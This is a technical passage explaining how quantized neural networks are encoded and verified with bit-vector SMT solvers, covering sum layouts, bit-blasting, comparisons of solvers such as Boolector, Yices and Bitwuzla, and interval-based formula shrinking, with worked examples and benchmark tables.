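(assert (and (bvsle (_ bv0 4) x1) (bvsle x1 (_ bv2 4))))
(assert (and (bvsle (_ bv0 4) x2) (bvsle x2 (_ bv2 4))))

; claim 1: the output never exceeds 2
(push 1)
(assert (bvsgt y (_ bv4 4)))
(check-sat)                     ; unsat
(pop 1)

; claim 2: if x2 is at most 0.5, the output is positive
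(push 1)
(assert (bvsle x2 (_ bv1 4)))
(assert (= y (_ bv0 4)))
(check-sat)                     ; sat
(get-value (x1 x2 s t y))
(pop 1)
```

SMT-LIB writes the operator before its arguments, and `(_ bv3 9)` is the number 3 in nine bits. This notation has no minus sign, so the script uses `bvneg` to get −1. The comparisons `bvslt` ("less than"), `bvsle` ("at most"), `bvsgt` ("greater than") and `bvsge` ("at least") treat their arguments as signed numbers. The clamped value lies between 0 and 6, so `extract` can keep only its four lowest bits without changing the value. In a larger network, y would be an input of the next layer. The script puts the negated claim between `push` and `pop` so that it applies to only one query.

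The example is small enough to check by hand. The nine possible inputs give these stored outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ = 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

No output is greater than 4, which represents 2, so the first query is unsatisfiable and the first claim holds. The second query has exactly one solution:

| Variable | Bits returned | Integer | Fractional bits | Value |
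|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0001 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| s | 111111111 | −1 | 2 | −0.25 |
| t | 000000000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nine ones in s equal 511 as an unsigned number. The top bit is 1, so the signed value is 511 − 2⁹ = −1. Since s has two fractional bits, it represents −1/4. The shift rounds this down to −1/2, which is stored as −1 in units of one half, and adding the bias of 1 gives 0.

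The second claim is true over the real numbers, where the neuron's smallest value for x₂ ≤ 0.5 is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. A real-valued verifier would therefore prove the claim and miss the failure on the device. The failure also depends on the direction of rounding. Signed division with `bvsdiv` rounds towards zero. If `(bvsdiv s (_ bv2 9))` replaces the shift, the same input gives a stored output of 1, and the second query becomes unsatisfiable.

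In this example s only ranges from −2 to 6, so four bits would have been enough, but not for every 4-bit input. With x₁ = 7, the first product is 21, which wraps around to 5 in four bits.

### Linear and balanced sums

A long sum can have its brackets in different places. A processor usually adds one product after another to a single accumulator, which gives a linear layout. For four products p₁ to p₄, this is:

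((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄

Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum into two equal parts, split each part again, and continue until single products remain. The result is a balanced layout:

(p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)

A sum of 784 products takes 783 additions in either layout. In the linear layout the first product passes through all 783, whereas in the balanced layout no product passes through more than 10. A user who wants the balanced layout has to write the brackets explicitly, because the bit-vector theory defines `bvadd` with more than two arguments as addition from left to right, which is the linear layout.

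Moving the brackets is safe in the same cases as reordering a sum: in a wide enough register, or if every addition wraps around. Wrap-around arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 2^m, which does not depend on how the additions are grouped. Saturation can change the result, as a calculation with signed 4-bit numbers (−8 to 7) shows:

| Rule for each addition | (7 + 7) − 7 | 7 + (7 − 7) |
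|---|---|---|
| Wide register | 14 − 7 = 7 | 7 + 0 = 7 |
| Wrap-around | −2 − 7 = −9, which wraps to 7 | 7 + 0 = 7 |
| Saturation | 7 − 7 = 0 | 7 + 0 = 7 |

The encoding of Giacobbe and colleagues can use either layout because its accumulator is wide enough for every partial sum and it clamps only the final result. A device that saturates each addition needs a different formula, one that clamps after every addition and adds in the same order as the device. That order may not be fixed, because some processors reorder operations to use their hardware better, which Colbert and colleagues warn can make the result of a saturating sum unpredictable.

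Overflow tests also depend on the layout. With wrap-around, both expressions in the table equal 7, but `bvsaddo` is true for 7 + 7 and false for every addition in the other expression. A test on the balanced formula therefore doesn't show whether the device's partial sums overflow. The bound based on the total magnitude of the weights still applies to those sums, because it holds for every order of addition.

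Graphics processors also rely on being able to reorder additions when they split a sum among many units. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, compared two GPU kernels for the 8-bit layers of the language model Qwen3-1.7B and found bit-identical outputs in only 8 of 196 layers. Integer sums that cannot overflow are the same in any order, so Chen attributes the differences to the scaling and rounding after the accumulator. When Chen requantized the model with power-of-two scales, the outputs matched in all 196 layers.

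### The effect of the layout on solving time

Giacobbe and colleagues compared the layouts on their 784-64-32-10 classifier. They trained it in floating point with ReLU-7 activations, then quantized it to precisions from 6 to 10 bits, keeping the input pixels at 8 bits. They checked the network's robustness on 300 test images, using a distance of one shade of grey for the first 200 and two for the rest. Each query had a 16-hour limit, and the 14-core machine ran 14 queries at a time.

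The solver Boolector had these median runtimes:

| Layout | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3 h 25 min | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Balanced | 18 min | 1 h 29 min | 3 h 41 min | 5 h 34 min | 8 h 58 min |

At 6 bits, the balanced layout was about 11 times faster than the linear layout, although the two formulas are equivalent. Above 6 bits, the linear layout timed out on every query. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the balanced layout's runtime as roughly doubling with each additional bit, but the median runtimes grew less regularly, almost fivefold from 6 to 7 bits and by factors of 1.5 to 2.5 after that.

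The paper states that the balanced layout allowed Boolector to check all instances, but its accuracy comparison covers only the 244 images for which every precision finished in time, so some runs probably exceeded the time limit. The benefit of balancing was also shown with only one solver, because the other three tested failed on the 6-bit network with both layouts.

Giacobbe and colleagues report the speed-up but do not explain it. One plausible reason is that the chains of additions are shorter. In the linear layout, a change to one input can alter hundreds of partial sums in succession, and the solver has to propagate the change through all of them.

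They also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons and the balanced layout. At 6 bits, they proved robustness for 99% of the tested images, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every query timed out.

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) rewrote the sum in another way in *Neural Model Checking*. They used the same three-step encoding with the solver Bitwuzla and found that negative numbers slowed it down considerably. They therefore added up the products with positive weights and the magnitudes of the products with negative weights separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. This leaves one subtraction per neuron and makes every multiplication non-negative. They also replaced each multiplication by a constant with shifts and additions. For example, 6x becomes 4x + 2x, which is x shifted left by two places plus x shifted left by one. Both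 changes sped up the solver, and neither changes the result under wrap-around or in a wide enough register.

### Two copies of a network in one formula

Robustness compares the output for a changed input with a class that is already known, so the formula needs only one copy of the network's equations. Properties that compare two unknown inputs need two copies, with the same weights but separate variables for every neuron. The input condition relates the two inputs, and the output condition relates the two outputs.

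The fairness property of Giacobbe and colleagues has this form. With u and v for the two students and f for the grade predictor, it is:

if uᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i except gender, and the genders differ, then |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ β

The negated output condition becomes "f(u) − f(v) > β or f(v) − f(u) > β". Both outputs lie between 0 and M, so their difference fits in a signed word of the same width. To find the largest gap the network can produce, Giacobbe and colleagues raised β step by step until the formula became unsatisfiable. The solver searches over all possible pairs of students, not only those in the data.

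In the neuron from the SMT-LIB example, if the two inputs have the same x₁ and their x₂ values differ by one step, or 0.5, the outputs differ by 0.25 in real arithmetic. In the table of stored outputs, neighbouring entries in a row differ by 0 or 1. The query with β = 0 is therefore satisfiable, for instance with (0, 0) and (0, 1), which give outputs of 1 and 0, and the query with β = 1 is unsatisfiable. One output step represents 0.5, so rounding doubles the largest possible effect of this change from 0.25 to 0.5.

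The two copies can also have different weights or precisions. If both receive the same input, the formula can express how far a 6-bit version of a network may deviate from an 8-bit version. Before comparing the outputs, the formula shifts the one with fewer fractional bits to the left so that both have the same unit. In a 2019 preprint of their paper, Giacobbe and colleagues studied a related question, measuring how the behaviour of an inverted-pendulum controller differs between precisions.

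*Neural Model Checking* uses two evaluations of a network to prove properties of digital circuits. The network assigns a number to each state of the circuit, combined with an automaton that recognizes forbidden behaviour. This number must never rise from one clock cycle to the next, and it must fall whenever the automaton leaves a marked state. If both rules hold, the circuit can pass through marked states only finitely often, which rules out the forbidden behaviour. With V for the network, the solver looks for a violation:

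the circuit can move from state p to state q, and V(p) − m < V(q)

Here m is 1 if p is marked and 0 otherwise. The first condition, which describes the circuit, is already a bit-vector formula. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues quantize the network so that the whole query stays in one theory, because solvers often perform worse when a formula mixes bit-vectors with real numbers. If the solver finds a violating transition, they add it to the training data and retrain the network.

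Their networks had two hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons. With a five-hour limit per task, the method completed 180 of 194 verification tasks, compared with 156 for the better of two commercial tools. Solving the formula took longer than training the network in 97% of the tasks.

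## How solvers decide bit-vector formulas

A QF_BV formula for a network contains additions, multiplications and shifts on whole words, but most solvers decide it by bit-blasting. They translate it into a propositional formula with a Boolean variable for each bit and pass the result to a SAT solver. *Bit-Precise Interpolation in Bitwuzla* (Niemetz and Preiner, 2026) still describes this as the main procedure of Bitwuzla, the successor of Boolector. Before bit-blasting, a solver can simplify the formula and try to guess a solution, which both take less computation.

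### Rewriting and local search

Bit-blasting can make a formula much larger, so solvers first simplify it at the word level, as Niemetz (2024) explains in *Tackling Scalability Issues in Bit-Vector Reasoning*. A rewriting rule replaces a term with a simpler one that has the same value. For example, 8x becomes a left shift by three places, and "if c then p else p" becomes p. Rules that compute with constants simplify little in a network, because its weights are constants but its inputs are not. For this reason, Sena and colleagues saw no improvement from propagating constants, although other simplifications helped considerably.

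Some solvers then try local search. They give every input a value, evaluate the formula, and pick a condition that is false. They work backwards through the operations from the value that would make this condition true to an input, change that input, and evaluate again. To go backwards through a multiplication, they need to know whether s × x = t has a solution for x. With wrap-around, it has one exactly when t ends in at least as many zero bits as s. For 8-bit words, 6x = 10 has the solution x = 87, since 6 × 87 = 522 = 2 × 256 + 10, but 6x = 9 has none.

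Local search can find an adversarial attack but cannot prove that none exists, so it doesn't help with robust images, and most images in the benchmarks are robust. At 8 bits, Giacobbe and colleagues found no attack on 88.9% of the images they compared, so those queries were unsatisfiable.

### An adder as clauses

A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause joins variables or negated variables with "or". To translate an addition, the bit-vector solver builds a circuit that performs it and describes each part in clauses.

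The basic part is a full adder, which adds three bits: one from each number and the carry c from the position to the right. It produces a sum bit s and a carry d for the next position. The carry is 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1, which takes six clauses:

(¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ d), (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d), (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d)

(a ∨ b ∨ ¬d), (a ∨ c ∨ ¬d), (b ∨ c ∨ ¬d)

The first clause forces d to be 1 if a and b are both 1. The sum bit s is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Encoding this takes eight clauses, each of which excludes the wrong sum bit for one combination of inputs. For example, (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ ¬s) excludes s = 1 when a, b and c are all 0. A full adder needs 14 clauses and two new variables, or five gates in hardware. An m-bit addition is a chain of m full adders, and dropping the last carry makes the result wrap around.

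### Multiplication by a weight

Shifting by a constant costs nothing, because it only changes which variable stands in which position. The expense of multiplying by a weight comes from the additions, one fewer than the number of ones in the weight's binary form. The weight 5 is 101 in binary, so 5x = 4x + x needs one addition. For an unsigned 4-bit number x with bits x₃x₂x₁x₀, the columns are:

| Position | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
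|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | | x₃ | x₂ | x₁ | x₀ | 0 | 0 |
| x | | | | x₃ | x₂ | x₁ | x₀ |
| Carry in | c₆ | c₅ | c₄ | c₃ | | | |

Positions 0 and 1 copy bits of x, and position 6 copies the last carry. Only position 3 adds three unknown bits, so it needs a full adder, which takes 14 clauses. Positions 2, 4 and 5 each add two bits, which takes seven clauses per position. The whole multiplication therefore takes 14 + 3 × 7 = 35 clauses.

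Multiplying by a negative weight can take many more operations. In a 22-bit word, −3 has 21 ones and a single zero, so a solver that applies the same method directly performs 20 additions, whereas computing 3x and subtracting it takes two operations. This may be why *Neural Model Checking* gained speed by separating positive from negative weights.

Multiplying two unknown 22-bit words takes about 231 full adders and 253 "and" gates. Training has already fixed the network's weights, so the encoding can use smaller circuits. Multiplying by a constant weight with four ones in binary takes at most 3 × 22 = 66 full adders.

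### The size of a neuron and of a layer

These costs give a rough size for a neuron with k inputs and B-bit values. Suppose half the bits of each weight are ones. Each product then takes B/2 − 1 additions, and adding up the products and the bias takes k more, for a total of kB/2. By the width rule of Giacobbe and colleagues, each addition is 2B + log₂ k bits wide. The neuron therefore needs about

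kB(2B + log₂ k) / 2

full adders. For 64 inputs, this gives:

| Bits per value | Additions | Width | Full adders | Gates | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 192 | 18 | 3,456 | 17,280 | 48,384 |
| 8 | 256 | 22 | 5,632 | 28,160 | 78,848 |
| 10 | 320 | 26 | 8,320 | 41,600 | 116,480 |

The number of products affects the size almost proportionally, and the number of bits affects it somewhat less than quadratically. The clamp adds only a few gates per bit. For the 784-64-32-10 classifier of Giacobbe and colleagues at 8 bits, the same estimate gives:

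| Layer | Neurons | Inputs per neuron | Width | Full adders | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 64 | 784 | 26 | 5,218,304 | 26.1 million |
| Second hidden | 32 | 64 | 22 | 180,224 | 0.9 million |
| Output | 10 | 32 | 21 | 26,880 | 0.1 million |

The first hidden layer accounts for 96% of the circuit because each of its neurons takes the whole image as input. The real formula is smaller because some weights are zero and most pixels of an MNIST image are black. If a black pixel can change by only one shade, seven of its eight bits stay 0, and the solver can remove the gates that depend on them.

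However, size does not explain the solving times. From 6 to 10 bits, the 64-input neuron grows 2.4-fold, while Boolector's median time on the classifier grew about thirtyfold. Sena and colleagues attribute the benefit of a balanced layout to a smaller formula, but both layouts contain the same number of additions.

### Why unsatisfiability is hard to prove

A SAT solver alternates between guessing and propagating. It sets a variable to 0 or 1, then finds clauses that only one unassigned variable can still make true, and sets those variables accordingly. If some clause becomes false, the solver works out which guesses caused the conflict, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks. If a conflict remains when there are no guesses left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable.

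The solver can stop as soon as it finds a solution. Once it has chosen values for all of a network's input bits, propagation alone computes every neuron's value. To prove unsatisfiability, the solver must learn clauses that together exclude every permitted input.

Carries make this difficult. In 01111111 + 00000001 = 10000000, changing the last bit of the second number to 0 changes all eight bits of the result. ReLU depends on the top bit of the sum, which can in turn depend on every bit to its right, so the solver often has to guess many low bits before propagation determines whether a neuron is active.

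The clauses also hide the fact that the sum is linear. Suppose x and y are 3-bit numbers, both at most 4, and the query asks whether x + y can reach 9. In linear arithmetic, adding x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 4 gives x + y ≤ 8, which settles the question. In clauses, x ≤ 4 becomes (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₁) and (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₀), which fix no bit of x by themselves. The solver has to guess, for instance that x₂ is 1:

- If x₂ = 1, the other bits of x are 0 and no carry reaches position 2. The sum can then reach 8 only if y₂ = 1, which makes y = 4. The sum is exactly 8, a contradiction.
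- If x₂ = 0, the sum can reach 8 only if y₂ = 1 and a carry arrives from the right. But y₂ = 1 makes the other bits of y 0, so there is no carry, another contradiction.

One guess is enough for two numbers, but a neuron may add hundreds. The solver then has to rederive bounds on the partial sums as clauses about their bits, which clause learning cannot always do efficiently. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with one pigeon in each. Adding up inequalities proves this in a few steps, whereas a proof by clause learning alone grows exponentially with n.

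In *Tight Error Analysis in Fixed-point Arithmetic*, Simić, Bemporad and colleagues (2022) compared solving times for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas on a related problem, checking whether rounding errors in a fixed-point control program could exceed a given bound. Their formulas had between 170,000 and 1 million Boolean variables. The satisfiable ones took up to about half an hour to solve, and the unsatisfiable ones took up to a few days.

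They contrast this with much shorter times reported for general-purpose programs whose formulas had up to 20 million variables. They conjecture that aligning and truncating numbers creates intricate dependencies between some bits while discarding others. An integer layer has the same pattern, since every neuron adds many products and then drops the low bits of the result.

### Different solvers, opposite rankings

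Giacobbe and colleagues ran four solvers with default settings on the 6-bit classifier, and only Boolector succeeded. Z3 and Yices2 ran out of time, and CVC4 ran out of memory. The 14 simultaneous runs shared 64 GB of memory and 128 GB of swap space, an average of less than 14 GB per run for the two combined. The ranking agreed with the QF_BV results of SMT-COMP 2019, the annual competition for SMT solvers.

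Sena and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking. They used ESBMC, a software model checker that translates C code into SMT formulas, and found Yices the fastest solver, at times by two orders of magnitude. Simić and colleagues also used ESBMC for part of their study. They ran an iterative control algorithm for increasing numbers of iterations, with a limit of one hour per query. For comparison, they also solved the problem with MiniSat, a plain SAT solver, on formulas from another model checker, CBMC. The times in seconds were:

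| Iterations | MiniSat (CBMC) | Yices | CVC4 | Z3 | Boolector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 24.2 | 92.9 | 172.3 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 26.7 | 69.3 | 849.9 | 2,191.5 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 140.8 | timeout | timeout |
| 10 | 19.8 | 81.7 | 3,338.5 | timeout | timeout |

At three iterations, Yices was about 80 times faster than Boolector.

One possible explanation is that the formulas use different logics. ESBMC's include arrays, since C programs keep their data in arrays, while those of Giacobbe and colleagues contain only bit-vectors. A solver that is fast at bit-blasting can still lose time on arrays. Simić and colleagues point out that Yices had done consistently well in the competition's QF_AUFBV category, which combines bit-vectors with arrays and uninterpreted functions (functions with no fixed meaning, except that equal arguments give equal results).

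The queries differed in other ways too. All the queries in the table are satisfiable, whereas most of those for the MNIST classifier are not. The networks of Sena and colleagues were also far smaller, with 25 inputs or fewer, and ESBMC simplified the formulas before the solver received them. None of these studies varied one factor at a time. Isolating the effect of arrays would require writing the same network in both logics and running every solver on both versions.

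The solver versions tested are also old. *CVC5 at the SMT Competition 2021* (Barrett, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) describes a new bit-blasting solver for cvc5, CVC4's successor, with CaDiCaL as the default SAT solver, so CVC4's failure is weak evidence about cvc5. Bitwuzla was the best solver across the logics it supports at SMT-COMP 2023, according to *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions* (Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar, 2024). However, competition results cover many kinds of problems, and the experiments above show how much a ranking can depend on the formulas.

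### Postponing the expensive operations

Niemetz, Preiner and Zohar extended Bitwuzla so that it does not have to bit-blast every multiplication, division and remainder. Teuber, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2020) had built a similar scheme on top of Boolector. The new version of Bitwuzla replaces a product x × s by a fresh variable t and solves the simpler formula. If that is unsatisfiable, so is the original, because the replacement only allowed more solutions. If the solver finds a solution in which t is not the product, it adds a fact that excludes the error, trying these kinds in order:

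1. general properties of multiplication, for example that t is odd exactly when x and s are both odd
2. further properties that the researchers generated automatically with cvc5
3. the correct result for the current values, for example that x = 3 and s = 6 imply t = 18
4. the full circuit for the multiplication, as a last resort

For 4-bit words, the general and generated properties exclude 94% of the wrong combinations of x, s and t. The new version solved 14,142 of 15,000 equivalence checks at widths from 16 to 8,192 bits, while ordinary Bitwuzla solved 11,961. It also did much better on 256-bit formulas from verifying smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). But it solved 13 fewer of the QF_BV problems in the SMT-LIB library and was 33% slower on those that both versions solved.

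Niemetz and colleagues do not describe any of their five benchmark sets as containing quantized networks, and two features of the method suggest that such networks would benefit little from it. By default, it applies only to words of at least 32 bits, but the accumulators in the tables above have 18 to 26. It also never postpones additions, which make up most of a neuron's circuit when the weights are constants. *Neural Model Checking* used Bitwuzla on quantized networks, but its networks had only 13 hidden neurons.

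Another approach is to have many machines work on one formula. *Massively Parallel Bit-Precise Verification with Bitwuzla and Mallob* (Schreiber, Niemetz and Preiner, 2026) does this by connecting Bitwuzla to a distributed SAT solver. Robustness benchmarks are already easy to divide by image, but dividing them this way doesn't help when the query for a single image takes days.

### Translating bit-vectors into integers

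Zohar, Irfan and colleagues propose an alternative in *Bit-Precise Reasoning via Int-Blasting*. Int-blasting translates the bit-vector formula into an extension of integer arithmetic. An unsigned m-bit word becomes an integer from 0 to 2^m − 1, and a sum that wraps around becomes the remainder of the integer sum after division by 2^m. Operations on individual bits, such as a bitwise "and", have no direct counterpart in integer arithmetic and are hard to express efficiently.

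An integer layer hardly needs such operations. If the accumulator is wide enough, the remainders are unnecessary and the weighted sum stays linear. A right shift by F places becomes a division with remainder, s = 2^F × q + r, where r lies between 0 and 2^F − 1. For the neuron in the SMT-LIB example, which has one fractional bit, this gives:

s = 3x₁ − x₂, s = 2q + r, 0 ≤ r ≤ 1, t = q + 1

Clamping t to the range 0 to 6 adds a choice between three cases. For the inputs 0 and 1, s is −1, so q = −1, r = 1 and t = 0, as in the bit-vector version.

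The solver can now add inequalities directly. According to Barrett, Barbosa and colleagues, cvc5 first solves linear constraints over the real numbers, then uses extra inequalities and case splits to find integer values. Each rounding and clamp can still require a case split, so the exponential worst case remains.

In the comparison by Niemetz and colleagues, cvc5 solved 127,144 problems from the SMT-LIB library with int-blasting and 144,829 with bit-blasting. Of 1,224 problems about compilers for zero-knowledge proofs, it solved 304 with int-blasting and 40 with bit-blasting. These problems used only addition, multiplication and remainder on 510-bit words. A quantized layer uses similar operations but much shorter words, so it is unclear from these results which method would be faster.

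A solver can also combine the theories of integers and bit-vectors. In *Bit-Precise CHC Satisfiability Using Theory-Modular Reasoning*, Rappoport, Grumberg and Vizel (2026) divide a program's logical description into a part with only arithmetic, which they translate into integers, and a part with bitwise operations, which stays in bit-vectors. Their tool, Mosaic, passes facts between the two parts. In one example, a loop counts one variable up and another down, and the goal is to prove that their bitwise "exclusive or" is negative. Given two hours, the solver Spacer proved this for words of up to 9 bits with bit-vectors and up to 3 bits with integers. Mosaic proved it instantly for words of up to 62 bits.

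Rappoport and colleagues evaluated Mosaic on small programs that manipulate bits. Its advantage in the example comes from reasoning about a loop, and feed-forward networks have no loops. Dividing an integer layer the same way would put almost all of it in the arithmetic part.

### How much the choice of theory can matter

Vinayakumar (2026) compared two theories on the same question about low-precision arithmetic in *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic*. MXFP4 stores numbers in blocks of 32 four-bit floating-point values that share a power-of-two scale. A program computing the dot product of two blocks can apply the scales before or after adding the products. Vinayakumar asked for which scales both methods always give the same 32-bit floating-point result.

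The direct encoding uses the SMT theory of floating-point numbers. The alternative exploits the small number of possible values. Every element is a multiple of 1/2 no larger than 6, so every product is n/4 for an integer n between −144 and 144, and n can take only 37 different values. Within suitable limits on the scales, rounding and overflow occur only at the ends of the floating-point range. Vinayakumar proved that linear integer arithmetic can describe these cases exactly. The proofs took the following times in seconds:

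| Products | cvc5, integers | Bitwuzla, floating point | Z3, floating point | cvc5, floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 14.10 | 1,251.02 | over 3,600 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 499.10 | not run | over 3,600 |
| 8 | 4.78 | at least 69,238 | not run | not run |

For eight products, the integer proof took under five seconds and the floating-point proof took more than 19 hours. The integer times are averages of elapsed time and the floating-point times are processor time from single runs, but this difference in measurement cannot account for a ratio of more than 14,000. The two proofs at eight products also used different solvers, but with cvc5 alone, the integer version was still at least 4,000 times faster at four products.

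In a separate test with integers, Z3 took 3.1 seconds on a sum of 64 products with a linear layout and 6.9 seconds with a balanced one. The two queries used slightly different limits on the scales, so the times are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that balancing a sum helps mainly with bit-blasting.

The floating-point times reflect bit-blasting too, because Bitwuzla and cvc5 translate floating-point operations into bit-vectors. The resulting circuits have to align, round and normalize numbers as well as add them. Vinayakumar did not encode the integer query in bit-vectors, so the study does not separate the benefit of removing these extra steps from that of linear reasoning. A quantized layer already uses integer sums, so it could gain only from linear reasoning. A whole network also rounds and clamps at every neuron, and each step can add case splits that a single sum of products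 does not have.

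## Shrinking the formula before solving

Bit-blasting obscures simple facts about a sum, and the solver then spends time rederiving them from clauses. A verification tool can instead compute such facts before it writes the formula. Henzinger and colleagues compute bounds for every neuron and use them to remove unreachable branches of the clamp and shorten the bit-vectors. They also reuse products that several neurons share. Their baseline is the three-variable encoding with balanced sums.

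### Interval analysis of a small layer

Interval analysis works through the network one layer at a time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, give an example whose first layer has two neurons:

s₁ = 9x₁ − 20x₂ + 8

s₂ = 24x₁ + 17x₂ + 8

Inputs and outputs are unsigned 6-bit integers, and the weights have four fractional bits. Each neuron therefore shifts its sum right by four places and clamps the result to the range 0 to 63. Zhang and colleagues round to the nearest integer, which can be done by adding 8 (half of 16) before the shift.

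Suppose the original input is (10, 2) and each coordinate may change by up to ε = 4. Then x₁ lies between 6 and 14, and x₂ between 0 and 6, since an unsigned input cannot be negative. The smallest value of s₁ combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, because the weight of x₂ is negative:

9 × 6 − 20 × 6 + 8 = −58

The largest value is 9 × 14 − 20 × 0 + 8 = 134. The shift and the clamp never reverse the order of two numbers, so it is enough to apply them to the two ends of the interval. The shift turns −58 into −4 and 134 into 8, and the clamp raises −4 to 0. The same steps give the other ranges:

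| | Sum | After the shift | After the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, ε = 4 | −58 to 134 | −4 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| Second neuron, ε = 4 | 152 to 446 | 9 to 27 | 9 to 27 |
| First neuron, ε = 1 | 29 to 87 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Second neuron, ε = 1 | 241 to 323 | 15 to 20 | 15 to 20 |

In the first layer these bounds are exact for each neuron because the inputs vary independently, but later layers lose precision. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds the two outputs, y₁ and y₂. For ε = 1, the intervals allow a sum from 1 + 15 = 16 to 5 + 20 = 25. But y₁ reaches 5 only for the input (11, 1), and y₂ reaches 20 only for (11, 3). Over all nine possible inputs, the sum ranges from 18 to 23.

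More precise methods avoid some of this loss by tracking linear relations between neurons. Henzinger and colleagues chose plain intervals because the clamp bends at the cap as well as at zero, which makes linear relations less effective. The cap also stops any interval from growing beyond it. More precise bounds also take longer to compute, so they do not always save time overall.

### Removing branches of the clamp

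The clamp compares the shifted value t with 0 and with the cap M. If t lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, the bounds may settle one or both comparisons in advance:

| Bounds | Output |
|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | 0 |
| l ≥ M | M |
| l ≥ 0 and u ≤ M | t |
| l < 0 and 0 < u ≤ M | max(0, t) |
| 0 ≤ l < M and u > M | min(M, t) |
| l < 0 and u > M | max(0, min(M, t)) |

In the example with ε = 4, the first neuron needs only the comparison with 0, and the second needs no clamp. With ε = 1, neither neuron needs a clamp. If the bounds fix a neuron's output at 0 or M, its products in the next layer become constants, and its sum drops out of the formula.

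Henzinger and colleagues give a weaker condition for leaving out the clamp, u ≥ 0 and l ≤ M, in both the conference paper and the technical report. The interval from −4 to 8 meets this condition, but without a clamp the first neuron could output −4. The condition is presumably a misprint, because it would leave no intervals for the three cases that follow it. An implementation can safely leave out the clamp only when the whole interval lies between 0 and M, as in the table above.

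### Giving each variable only the bits it needs

The baseline chooses the width of an accumulator from the number of inputs and the word length. The bounds allow a narrower choice. For a signed variable between l and u, Henzinger and colleagues use

1 + log₂(max(|l|, |u|) + 1)

bits, rounded up. For the interval from −500 to 900, this is 1 + log₂ 901 ≈ 10.8, so the variable gets 11 bits. An 11-bit signed word covers −1,024 to 1,023, whereas a 10-bit word stops at 511. The rule occasionally gives one bit too many. For the interval from −8 to 7 it allocates five bits, although four are enough.

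In the example with ε = 4, s₁ needs nine bits. The general width rule of Henzinger and colleagues would give it 12 + log₂ 2 + 1 = 14 bits.

The bounds apply to the final sum, and a partial sum may fall outside them. The total is still correct as long as it fits in the bit-vector, because the additions wrap around.

### Reusing products

Many neurons in the next layer multiply the same neuron's value x, each by its own weight. When weights have few bits, many of these products are equal or differ only by a shift. If 3x and 6x both appear, the formula can compute 3x once and shift it left by one bit to get 6x.

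Henzinger and colleagues sort the outgoing weights of each neuron by magnitude. For every weight, they then look for a way to obtain the product from one that the formula already contains. For the weights 0, 3, −3, 5, 6 and 12, the procedure gives:

| Weight | How the formula obtains the product |
|---|---|
| 0 | the constant 0 |
| 3 | a new multiplication |
| −3 | the negative of 3x |
| 5 | a new multiplication |
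| 6 | 3x shifted left by one place |
| 12 | 3x shifted left by two places |

Only two multiplications remain. The published rules do not combine, so a weight of −6 would need a new multiplication, even though negating and shifting 3x would give the same product.

Combining the rules could remove many multiplications. Apart from its sign and a shift, every nonzero 6-bit weight is one of the 16 odd numbers from 1 to 31. A pixel that feeds 64 neurons would therefore need at most 15 multiplications, since multiplying by 1 requires no operation. All the additions that form the weighted sums would remain.

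### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on 6-bit classifiers for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. They used quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding so the weights can adapt to it. They describe the network as having layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons.

Each value of ε had its own group of test images. Boolector ran the baseline once with the SAT solver Lingeling and once with the newer CaDiCaL, and ran the simplified formulas with CaDiCaL. An instance counts as solved if the solver either proved robustness or found an attack within the time limit.

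| | Instances | Baseline, Lingeling | Baseline, CaDiCaL | Simplified, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| MNIST, ε = 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| MNIST, ε = 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| MNIST, ε = 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 1 | 87 | 2 | 44 | 76 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 2 | 90 | 0 | 7 | 73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 3 | 43 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

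The times per solved instance, in seconds, were:

| | Baseline, Lingeling | Baseline, CaDiCaL | Simplified, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, median | 8,803 | 2,798 | 5 |
| MNIST, mean | 8,789 | 3,931 | 90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, median | 6,927 | 3,105 | 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, mean | 6,927 | 3,474 | 49 |

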